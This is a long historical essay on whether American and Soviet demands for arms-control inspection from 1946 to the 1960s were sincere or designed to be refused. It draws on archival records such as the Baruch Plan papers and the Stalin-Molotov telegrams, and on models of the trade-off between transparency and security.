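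His evidence that Moscow would let such inspectors in was also thin. He had discussed control in detail with Khrushchev and his colleagues and was "sure that, for real disarmament, they will agree". He promised that serious negotiations would reveal "within a week" whether Khrushchev was sincere. The Ten-Nation Committee, in which he had placed his hopes, met for more than three months in 1960 without settling the question.

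A different problem with the Soviet argument is that a government would refuse to reveal its bases before its rival disarmed whether it feared attack or planned to cheat.

### What private papers and concessions should reveal

If Western demands were sincere, Western files should contain studies of how many inspectors were needed and plans for receiving Soviet inspectors in return. Western officials might have expected a refusal, but they should have regarded it as a loss. When Moscow gave ground on inspection, they should have moved closer to signing without adding new conditions. If, in addition, Soviet offers were propaganda, Soviet files should discuss audiences and slogans and show little preparation for foreign inspectors or real cuts. Moscow should have responded to Western concessions on disarmament by finding new reasons to keep inspectors out.

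If the West used inspection demands to avoid disarming, its files should show that officials preferred a Soviet refusal to an agreement, or that the military opposed disarmament even with perfect inspection. Soviet concessions should have alarmed Washington and led to new demands. Soviet files should contain serious plans for cutting forces and terms for admitting inspectors. Revisionist historians of the Baruch Plan have looked for such evidence in the papers of 1946, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista has looked for it in the case of the Soviet concessions of May 1955.

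The council meeting at which Stassen spoke in January 1956 supports parts of both accounts. The U.S. State Department memorandum sets out what he would have given Moscow in return for accepting the inspectors. During the first year of aerial inspection, the United States would have cut its forces from 2.8 to 2.5 million men, about 11 per cent, if the Soviet Union made similar cuts. Perhaps two years after Moscow accepted, both sides would have stopped producing nuclear material for weapons. The plan included no end to nuclear tests, no elimination of existing nuclear weapons and no drastic cut in armed forces for about five years. If Moscow said yes, Stassen also wanted the United States to take another "hard look" before going ahead. If Soviet leaders had read this, they would have recognised the control without disarmament that they complained about.

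Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that the Soviet Union would "never, never agree" to inspection on the scale the plan required, and that the world would doubt the proposal was sincere. He thought perhaps a thousand inspectors would be enough to prevent a surprise attack if they concentrated on bombers and missiles. Dulles therefore wanted to reduce the demand he expected Moscow to reject, which is the opposite of designing it to be refused. Later in the meeting, however, he called disarmament proposals "probably an operation in public relations". He did not expect any disarmament until the Russians showed good faith, but he thought the United States had to seem to strive for it or risk isolation. Stassen replied that the best propaganda would come from proposals the country was prepared to carry out.

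Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that the Soviets would accept the American offer. He believed that they would break any agreement when it suited them, and warned that once the United States made such an offer, its allies would not let it withdraw. So he opposed the offer partly because he thought his government would have to honour it. Distrust was the reason for demanding inspection, but Radford distrusted Moscow so much that the inspection system Stassen proposed did not satisfy him, and he doubted that inspection would help.

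Eisenhower described the problem as bargaining with "a fellow whose good faith we have every reason to doubt". He shared Dulles's pessimism about the Soviet answer, but said the size of the inspection system alone would never decide that answer. He praised Stassen's work but refused to let the council approve the plan, even conditionally, and asked instead for a draft speech to test how the allies and world opinion would react.

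## The view that the talks could fail without bad faith

Both governments could have wanted an agreement and still found no terms that were safe for both. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this idea mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They start by asking why rivals don't avoid arms races, since weapons are expensive and two rivals who finish evenly matched would both have done better to agree on the same balance at the start. Fear of cheating is not a full explanation, because a country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. One also has to explain why countries so often refuse to do that.

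Coe and Vaynman argue that any inspection, such as the Open Skies flights, also reveals things that would help in an attack. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### How inspection can rule out a deal

In the model, one country could arm and another tries to monitor it. The monitoring country can offer concessions in return for restraint, and it can respond to cheating with an attack or its own arms build-up. A deal survives only if cheating is likely enough to be caught that the first country prefers to keep its promise, and if inspectors don't learn so much that the monitoring country would rather break the deal and use what it knows.

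An invented example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a treaty would be worth 25 points each to Northland and Southland, compared with an arms race. Southland would gain 100 points by secretly building bombers, but nothing if inspectors caught it. With a 75 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 25 points on average, the same as honesty, so Northland needs at least that chance. Suppose also that each ten percentage points of detection give Northland military information worth 3 points if it breaks the treaty. At 75 per cent the information is worth 22.5 points, less than the treaty, so Northland keeps its word and Southland can safely admit the inspectors. Any chance of detection from 75 to about 83 per cent meets both sides' requirements.

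If Southland keeps its bombers next to its air defences, the inspectors might learn twice as much, gaining information worth 6 points for each ten percentage points of inspection. At 75 per cent, the information would be worth 45 points, and Northland would do better to break the treaty. Southland can safely accept inspection only up to about 42 per cent, and at that level it would cheat. Sharing out the gains differently does not help. The treaty is worth 50 points to the two countries together, but perfect inspection would give Northland information worth 60, and with weaker inspection Southland would need a larger reward to stay honest than the treaty could provide. Both countries want the treaty, but no level of inspection would keep both of them to it.

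The temptation to cheat is not enough to cause this result. If the inspectors learned nothing else of military value, a 97.5 per cent chance of detection would deter Southland from cheating even if it stood to gain 1,000 points. How severe the trade-off is depends on what lies near whatever inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into bombs, which might require them to search many military bases. Inspection also does more harm to a closed country than to an open one, so the model accounts for the Soviet Union's greater resistance without assuming that it planned to cheat.

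The model assumes that some deal would leave both sides better off, so it excludes Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers no agreement to mutual restraint. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants nuclear superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. That is reasonable for a government as a whole, but an air force may not regard its own budget as a cost.

### Tests in Iraq, between the wars and in the Cold War

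Coe and Vaynman test the model on three rivalries that, by their calculation, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The most recent is between the United States and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that protected him. That service also had the job of concealing the weapons programmes, so the inspectors had reason to visit it. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Washington was encouraging plots to overthrow Saddam. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden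 weapons.

The Iraqi case is strong evidence that a government may refuse inspection even when it has no forbidden weapons to hide, but weaker evidence that both sides wanted a deal. Coe and Vaynman believe the United States and Iraq would have avoided war if inspection had not endangered the regime. Their view assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had no such weapons.

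Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. British records show that Britain, an open democracy, resisted inspection to hide its weakness, a motive missing from Noel-Baker's story of admirals protecting their battleships. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted the British promise to defend it against Germany.

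Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War attempts to limit long-range weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers without inspections, because American satellites could by then count Soviet silos. The negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could not see the missiles inside. Better satellites clearly helped, but Coe and Vaynman also note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, and by 1972 it had largely caught up. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the better satellites or the Soviet buildup mattered more.

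Their other comparison, between the failed and successful talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, has a similar difficulty because the Americans narrowed their inspection demands in the same years that a new Soviet leadership decided inspection was less dangerous than its generals had claimed.

### Divided governments

Coe and Vaynman treat each country as a single decision-maker, whereas Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist, studied the test-ban talks as a struggle within governments as well as between them. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, gives two reasons why the powers failed to agree on verification. The first resembles the trade-off. Each superpower insisted on checking the other as an adversary, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy. The second is that opponents of a treaty made these real difficulties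 worse to block it, which they could do by asking for a little more certainty than the other side could give.

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with a foreign government and also with the people at home who must approve the result. A treaty is possible only if some terms would satisfy the domestic audiences in both countries. This condition is hard to meet in the United States. Science and Global Security's *The Politics of Verification* (1993) points out that the Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so just over a third of senators can block one.

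Suppose Southland would accept 50 inspectors, and Northland's foreign minister thinks 40 are enough. The last few senators needed to ratify the treaty insist on 100, because they want a treaty that will hold. The air force chief also asks for 100, but wants no treaty, and would ask for 200 if Southland agreed to 100. Northland proposes 100 and Southland refuses. The minister, the senators and the air force chief all supported the same number, so the number doesn't show which of them hoped for a refusal.

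Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels block treaties only because inspection is dangerous. If it were safe, they argue, the two countries could adopt whatever level satisfied the most sceptical official. This would win over the senators in the example but not the air force chief, and some American officials did resemble the chief. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher follows the test-ban talks up to the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete ban was not an American priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. Gallagher writes that opponents of a ban had misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring of Soviet tests and then called those uncertainties a fatal flaw.

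Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, describes the domestic politics behind Nixon's instruction to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on multiple warheads. The Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed a ban. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought that winning their support would require giving up too much. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, concluded with regret that the United States had not been willing to negotiate seriously for a ban. If Nixon chose the inspection demand to avoid a fight with the Pentagon, he designed it to be refused, but for domestic reasons rather than for propaganda. Miller also points out that the same domestic obstacles protect the country from bad agreements.

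Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

### The offer to stop making material for bombs

In 1957 the United States made a test ban conditional on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, a condition Nogee called a joker. The longer history of the American proposal to end production shows how a government can sincerely want an agreement that its rival has good reason to refuse.

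The White House (1956) summary of a conference on 11 September 1956 records an early argument over ending the production of fissile material for weapons. Stassen proposed that from July 1957 all newly produced fissile material should go to peaceful uses, under international inspection. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to continue stockpiling for at least two more years. Admiral Radford said that a halt before then would mean revising all the war plans, and he doubted that a reliable inspection system was possible. Eisenhower told them that some other way must be found. He worried about the cost of the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons to many more countries.

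Radford also complained that such policies made it hard for the military to plan. Eisenhower expected the Soviet Union to refuse and told him to assume that there would be no agreement. He still hoped for one and wanted the United States to work toward it, partly for the psychological effect and partly because a real opening might appear. He recalled that the talks on Austrian independence had seemed hopeless a week before the Soviet Union suddenly accepted it.

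Eisenhower had good military reasons to hope for an agreement to stop producing fissile material. According to the National Security Archive, by 1960 the United States was producing enough for more than 7,000 weapons a year, up from about 140 at the start of the 1950s. On 18 February 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter told the National Security Council that stopping production would preserve a ten-to-one lead over the Soviet Union. Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates and General Twining objected that air-defence and anti-missile weapons would need much more material. Eisenhower called Gates's reservations one-sided, because verifying a halt would give the United States "broad access all through the Soviet Union". He thought the proposal was good whether or not Moscow accepted it.

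The access that Eisenhower counted as a benefit made the proposal dangerous for Moscow. A secret American study in January 1960 estimated that inspecting the Oak Ridge uranium plant alone would take nearly 370 people to give reasonable grounds for suspecting the diversion of half a per cent of its output. It cited an estimate of 13,000 staff for a worldwide system. The following year, a panel led by James Perkins, the president of Cornell University, thought that 350 inspectors in the Soviet Union would probably detect an annual diversion of 2 per cent or more of the Soviet stockpile, and that their access would improve American intelligence. Officials would hardly have needed such detailed secret estimates if they had wanted the proposal only for use in speeches.

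The military gradually became less hostile to a production halt. In July 1961 the Joint Chiefs concluded that a halt would not put the United States at a disadvantage, provided that verification worked, a test ban accompanied the halt and the country could keep making tritium, a bomb ingredient that decays and needs replacing. They expected an American lead of three to one if production stopped in mid-1963.

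Moscow was also aware of the American lead. In February 1964 Tsarapkin asked the American negotiator William Foster why the Soviet Union should accept a halt when the United States had been producing the material for five years longer. Foster replied that Washington had offered to transfer more of its existing stock to peaceful uses than it asked of Moscow. The American proposals set the ratio at 60 to 40, which would not have solved Tsarapkin's problem. If the United States had 300 tonnes and the Soviet Union 100, transfers of 60 and 40 tonnes would leave 240 and 60. The American stock would go from three times the size of the Soviet stock to four times.

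Washington made a more useful concession on inspection. Under its June 1964 plan, inspectors would stay outside the uranium plants and measure the electricity and uranium going in and the declared product coming out. They would have complete access to the plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, and could make a limited number of visits to suspected secret sites. If Washington had wanted a refusal, it would have had no reason to make inspection less intrusive.

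Some officials still saw benefits in a refusal. George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, advised in June 1961 that Moscow was unlikely to accept an offer linking a halt to limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, "but our public posture would be improved". Britain, which depended on American material for its weapons programme, privately told Washington in 1964 that it could not support the halt, so Soviet acceptance would have caused trouble within the alliance.

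The United States lost interest in a halt as the Soviet Union caught up. By the late 1960s the Joint Chiefs would no longer rule out a significant disadvantage from one. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later explained that a halt had become "less advantageous, if advantageous at all". In March 1969 Nixon and his advisers agreed that they could not abandon the proposal, but Nixon was content to "let it rest there". In 1982 the Soviet Union proposed a halt itself.

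The United States wanted an agreement most when the terms were worst for the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's offer was sincere, because he would have welcomed Soviet acceptance, but it was also one-sided. Nixon kept much the same offer open after his government had largely stopped wanting an agreement, which was closer to posturing. Moscow never accepted while the American lead was large, so the United States never had to show whether it would follow through.

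### How much of the gamesmanship thesis this explains

A one-sided offer can come from ordinary bargaining. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension between the benefits rivals would share under an agreement and each one's wish for the best terms. *The purposes of arms control* distinguishes three aims of negotiation (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that governments usually pursue several at once. Eisenhower's reasons for wanting to halt production were similarly mixed.

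Bargaining for advantage and the danger of inspection together explain much of the public record that Spanier and Nogee relied on. But they do not explain why a proposer would include a condition it did not need, such as, in Nogee's view, the veto clause in the Baruch Plan, or why a government would offer inspections that it would not allow on its own territory.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes made insincere offers of inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave the Americans the "moral high ground". A senior official involved in the 1964 freeze proposal later said that inspection was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported a proposal for unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities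 under a chemical weapons treaty. The Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose what it could not accept.

The trade-off makes this sort of gamesmanship less risky, because a government that knows its rival cannot safely admit inspectors can demand them loudly with little risk of having to admit any itself. In the SIPRI study, Krass concludes that the excessive American demands for inspection and the excessive Soviet resistance were both partly postures, but that there was also an honest disagreement behind them. He did not think anyone could measure how much was posture and how much was disagreement. The structural explanation therefore accounts well for why governments expected refusal, but judging whether a particular government also welcomed or engineered one requires evidence from its records.

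### The facts in dispute

One of the three questions of fact that divide all these accounts is what the people who settled the terms wanted. Spanier and Nogee think both sides wanted propaganda, while the one-sided accounts hold that one government was sincere and the other was not. Coe and Vaynman think that both sides usually wanted limits, and Gallagher would ask which officials one means. The American files on fissile production are unusually good evidence of what Eisenhower wanted, because they show him arguing for the proposal in secret against his own military advisers.

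Another question is whether the proposing government would have honoured the deal if the other side had accepted. Putnam distinguished a government that deliberately breaks its word from one that cannot get approval at home for what it has agreed. President Carter, for example, signed the second strategic arms treaty in 1979 but could not get it through the Senate. The two kinds of failure might have looked much the same to Moscow.

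The accounts also disagree about whether better terms could have changed the answer. According to Deadlock, they could not. If the trade-off was the obstacle, better terms could have helped, provided someone found a way to check one thing without exposing everything around it. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a country is complying, but both sides would have to trust it not to spy, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. For fissile material, less intrusive inspection was not enough, because Moscow also objected to the size of the American stockpile. In 1962 American officials were prepared to consider transfers in proportion to each side's stock, which would have prevented the American lead from growing, but a halt on those terms would still have kept the Soviet Union in second place.

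## The Baruch Plan of 1946 in American and Soviet records

The first American plan for controlling atomic weapons relied less on inspection than the proposals of the 1950s did. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what safeguards the United States should seek at the United Nations. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and John McCloy, who would argue with Khrushchev about hidden bombers fifteen years later. The committee assigned the details to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. The consultants mostly followed the ideas of one of their group, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The government published their work in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

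### Ownership in place of inspection

The consultants considered and rejected a treaty under which every country could develop atomic energy, provided it promised not to make bombs and let inspectors check. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, traces their reasoning to the fact that most of the steps that lead from a uranium mine to a bomb also lead to a power station. An inspector could see what a plant was doing without knowing what its owner meant to do with the product. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the material through every stage, which would take a great many people, all of whom would need to keep up with a fast-moving science.

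The consultants doubted that good scientists would want to do police work. They also thought so many foreign inspectors would cause constant friction and be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Countries that suspected one another would be tempted to start secret programmes as a precaution.

The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining and the operation of reactors that make plutonium. Countries could keep the harmless activities. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a national uranium mine is a violation whatever its purpose, and nobody has to guess at intentions. Other countries would also learn of the violation early, since mining is the first step in making a bomb. The Authority would do its own research so that no government could secretly get ahead of it.

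The report contained no punishments for violations. One member of the group imagined the ruler of an invented country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to seize the Authority's plant. The ruler would need about a year to produce a bomb, and in that time other countries could go to war with Ruritania using conventional weapons. Lilienthal admitted this was only a warning system, but he and Acheson thought absolute security was impossible.

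Even in this form, the plan required more of the Soviet Union than of the United States in the early stages. In his covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Acheson explained that the Authority would take over raw materials first, then industrial plants and finally explosives. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the committee declined to say when. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have handed over its uranium mines while the United States still had its bombs. The Americans would have given up some information early on, which the committee estimated might save a capable country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

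Oppenheimer, who had done most to shape the plan, clearly expected the Soviet Union to refuse it. According to *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. John M. Hancock*, on 5 April 1946 he called it "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". He recommended making "an honorable proposal" anyway, to find out whether Soviet leaders had the will to cooperate.

### Why Baruch wanted punishment without a veto

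Oppenheimer was speaking at the home of Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch had advised presidents since the First World War, and Congress trusted him not to give away atomic secrets. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he put in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards.

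According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but made one major change, to enforcement. In his speech of 14 June 1946, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the agreement. His delegation later listed the offences, which included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment.

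Nogee called this clause a joker because Moscow was known to value the veto and the control system could work without the clause. The American papers support him on both points. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants unanimously opposed sanctions when they met Baruch's team, apparently because they thought sanctions politically unworkable. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz also doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable. Baruch's own delegation pointed to the UN Charter's article on self-defence, as Nogee later did, and suggested widening the definition of an attack to include some preparations for one.

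The United States was also asking Moscow to give up its veto in atomic matters, after insisting on a veto for itself when the Charter was negotiated. American officials had wanted one because they would not let the Council send American troops into action without American consent. Baruch's clause would have removed the American veto in atomic matters too.

But during the drafting, Baruch gave a reason for the clause unrelated to provoking a refusal. He argued inside the government that a treaty without penalties would mislead the American public about how safe it was. He put the warning time at three months to a year and thought that new technology could shorten it. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the United Nations commission. He had originally wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, which Byrnes thought would be a serious mistake. In May he asked Admiral Leahy and other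 commanders how war itself could be outlawed. With ambitions that large, he might well have insisted on an unworkable clause while hoping that Moscow would accept it.

The veto clause was also poor propaganda, since an American who wanted Moscow to look bad would have done better to leave the veto alone. Bechhoefer, the former State Department official, thought the clause allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Soviet delegates could defend the Charter and the unity of the great powers, and spend less time explaining their objections to the control system itself.

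Acheson regarded the clause as a blunder. In a Department of State record from early November 1946, he complained that Baruch's emphasis on enforcement "had gotten us into an insoluble problem". He said that the peace forces described in the Charter would be useless against a major power, and that the government should stop "kidding" the American people about it. Without a veto, the Security Council could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but carrying out that vote would still have meant a world war.

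### The historians' dispute over the American monopoly

Revisionist historians base their case more on the American atomic monopoly than on the veto clause. Barton Bernstein, writing in the 1970s, emphasised that the plan would have let the United States keep its bombs through a long transition while the Soviet Union gave up the chance to build its own. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) describes an American government that put too much faith in a monopoly it expected to last. Larry Gerber, in a 1982 article on the Baruch Plan and the origins of the Cold War, connected the plan with a wider effort by the United States to shape the postwar world on its own terms.

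There is good evidence that the atomic monopoly made American officials less willing to compromise. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted by insisting on it: "After all, we've got it and they haven't". Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientific advisers on Acheson's committee, had estimated three or four, which turned out to be right. In May 1946 Time reported that American officials saw the bomb as a restraint on Soviet power and meant to "wait & see". The Department of Energy's historians found that officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the order of the stages.

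However, Baruch's remark would be odd if he hoped the Soviet Union would refuse. He seems to have believed that it would eventually have to give in. Even if the plan was an ultimatum, as its harshest critics believe, Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to accept it on his terms. The American nuclear monopoly did make a refusal easier to tolerate, because the United States would keep its bombs in the meantime, and some officials may have preferred that outcome.

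Other writers accept that the Americans meant what they proposed but think they gave too little thought to what Moscow could accept. Wu criticises the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and neglecting Soviet requirements. She thinks each government based its proposals on its own interests and idea of a desirable world order, and that the two could not be reconciled. Bernstein came to a fairly similar conclusion, that neither government would take the risks the other required for an agreement.

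The Americans made some preparations for the plan to be accepted. In the summer of 1946 Congress passed a domestic atomic energy law, which provided that an international agreement approved by the Senate or by Congress would override any conflicting part of the law. It also required the new American Atomic Energy Commission to give such an agreement "maximum effect". But the same law prohibited sharing industrial information with other countries until Congress had declared that effective safeguards existed, so Congress kept control of when an agreement would begin.

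Truman also tried a private approach, where there was no audience to impress. In November the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, asked to see Stalin about atomic control. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Dekanozov (1946), reported in a cable Smith's remark that Truman attached great importance to the question. Smith was not optimistic. He had just sent Washington an analysis stressing that Moscow was not going to abandon its "gigantic atomic research project".

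*Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. Franklin A. Lindsay* (Lindsay, 1946) is the best single record of the Americans' mixed motives, which were to compete for public opinion and to keep an agreement possible. Lindsay worked for Baruch, and on 8 November he and his colleague John Hancock discussed tactics with Acheson. They proposed that the commission's report set out the Soviet position beside the American one, without forcing Moscow to take a public stand against the plan. They thought Soviet leaders might then find it easier to change their minds. They would not have taken that trouble if they had wanted a refusal. But in the same conversation, Acheson agreed that the Americans should publicly attack a new Soviet proposal for general disarmament as insincere.

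On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most, abstained, as did Poland. In *Letter Accepting Resignation* (1947), Truman congratulated Baruch on the result, calling it "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal".

In 1947 the Soviet Union moved slightly towards the American position by suggesting that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked which cases the Soviet Union meant, because that would have moved the argument from the Security Council's veto to the less sensitive subject of how inspectors made their decisions. Wu blames Baruch for refusing to bargain, but Baruch had resigned on 4 January 1947, so the inflexibility cannot have been his alone. The Soviet concession was small, and the Americans'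 failure to explore it does not show that they would have backed out if the Soviet Union had accepted their terms in full.

The records therefore best fit the view that the United States expected the Soviet Union to refuse its plan. Individual officials may have welcomed the refusal, but the known reasons for the veto clause do not include a wish to cause it. Nobody can say whether the United States would have carried out the plan if the Soviet Union had accepted it. Truman endorsed "all the provisions which are in it" at a press conference in June (Truman Library, 1946), but the treaty would still have needed approval in Congress, and no date had been set for giving up the bombs.

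### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty that would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries with such weapons would destroy them within three months. Each government would pass laws to punish violations, and a committee would then study how to make sure that everybody complied. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone had agreed how to check that other countries were not building their own.

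In a later book that Wu quotes, Nogee thought the Soviet proposal was not really a plan and that Soviet statements about control were deliberately vague. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko told a committee at the end of July that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that no inspection could guarantee peace. He also said Moscow could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

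Like Nogee, Williams believes that the Soviet Union knew the Americans would refuse to disarm first. Moscow surely expected a refusal, but it had no reason to prefer one, because Gromyko's terms strongly favoured the Soviet side. If Truman had accepted them, the United States would have lost its bombs within three months, and Soviet scientists could have gone on working in secret.

### How Stalin and Molotov added inspection

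Telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show how the Soviet position on inspection changed in the autumn of 1946, when Molotov was at the United Nations in New York and Stalin was on holiday in Sochi. The historian David Holloway discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

The pressure for a change came partly from Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, to complain of the delegation's "passive defense". He thought the Soviet position was weak because Moscow appeared to oppose verification in principle. The Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev gave Lindsay that impression at about the same time, when he told him privately that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

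Molotov did not take the advice immediately. In *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946), he sent Stalin a four-point proposal for reducing armaments and banning the military use of atomic energy that contained nothing about inspection. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, but on 29 October Molotov still presented the four points to the General Assembly. He denounced the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else".

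On 7 November, in *Cable No. 198* (1946), Molotov reported that the American delegate and press were already "bombarding" the Soviet proposals because they lacked international control. He suggested adding a fifth point calling for permanent control within the Security Council system and special inspection bodies. He added that if the Assembly adopted it, the Soviet Union would have to produce more specific proposals. He was therefore offering inspection before his government had decided what the inspectors would do.

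Stalin approved two days later. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946), he asked Molotov to separate the two kinds of control. Inspection of a ban on atomic weapons could be permanent, but inspection of other armaments should end once the reductions were complete, because control after that would be "not to our advantage". He also thought it would be better to add the American proposal on inspection to the Soviet plan than to make a separate Soviet one, and that Molotov could call the result a Russian-American proposal.

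Molotov had drafted a text with two control commissions, one of which would operate only until countries had finished reducing their forces. On 26 November, in *Cable Nos. 423-424* (1946), he warned Stalin that this would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. He suggested leaving out the words that revealed the time limit and raising the matter later in the Security Council, and Stalin agreed.

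A few days later, Molotov was willing to give up the commissions. The United States had submitted a draft resolution on disarmament, and in *Cable Nos. 512-515* (1946) he proposed accepting it as a basis and trying to add the two commissions, but not insisting on them if it came to that. He hoped to turn the American draft into a joint text. He was not troubled by reports that Washington wanted no veto once a disarmament treaty was in force, because Moscow could refuse to sign a bad treaty, "if such a convention becomes a fact at all".

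Molotov also wanted to add a clause postponing governments' reports on the troops inside their own countries until the Security Council took up disarmament. A committee of the Assembly had decided that these reports were due by 1 January 1947. The Soviet Union had originally asked only about troops stationed abroad, and in a United Nations record of the December debate, a delegate complains that it voted against its own resolution after the Americans widened it. In *Incoming Cable No. 2209* (1946), Stalin advised against Molotov's clause because it was "too transparent" and other delegations would expose it and win an easy victory.

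### Managing an image without seeking a refusal

These telegrams strongly support the charge that Moscow was managing its image. Molotov proposed inspection because the Americans were criticising him for leaving it out. He hid the time limit because it would attract more criticism, and he was ready to drop the commissions within a month of suggesting them. Stalin judged one clause by whether other delegations would see through it. Meanwhile, he continued the crash programme he had launched in August 1945 to build a bomb. Holloway concludes that the care the two men took over the wording does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deprive the United States of any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, so he needed a respectable alternative to the Baruch Plan.

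But the telegrams do not show Stalin or Molotov writing terms to be refused. Molotov added a provision that the Americans had been demanding and hid a condition that they might have objected to. Stalin told him to accept the American draft as a basis and not to fight over every reservation. Both men wanted to agree on a joint text, and they largely succeeded. On 14 December the Assembly's political committee unanimously adopted a resolution that contained most of Molotov's wording.

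That success committed Moscow to very little, because the resolution recommended that others work out disarmament and control, and the Soviet Union could still block any treaty that followed. Other governments noticed that such texts were attractive. In December, the Australian delegation reported in *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* that it was trying to stop its allies from accepting "ambiguous and plausible compromises".

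Stalin came closest to making an offer he would not have honoured if the Americans had accepted it. He was happy for them to accept Soviet principles in a resolution, but if they had also accepted the ban on atomic weapons, he would have had to stop his own bomb programme or continue it in secret. The evidence for what he would have done is indirect, because the Americans never accepted the ban. The programme's existence does not prove he would have broken a ban, since the United States was also building bombs throughout the talks, and a government without any had good reason to keep working until it had a treaty.

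Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making a Soviet bomb, and he thought Stalin fully understood that Truman would not give up the American ones. By then Gromyko had reason to present the Soviet bomb as unavoidable, and he could only guess at Truman's intentions. But he had presented the Soviet proposal himself, and he was admitting that his own government would not have kept to it.

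## What American planners wrote about Soviet refusal, 1950 to January 1955

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so the United States could no longer bargain as the only nuclear power. In January 1950 President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting of the resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), which called for a rapid military build-up. Nitze's group also advised on negotiating with Moscow, although they expected little to come of talks for years.

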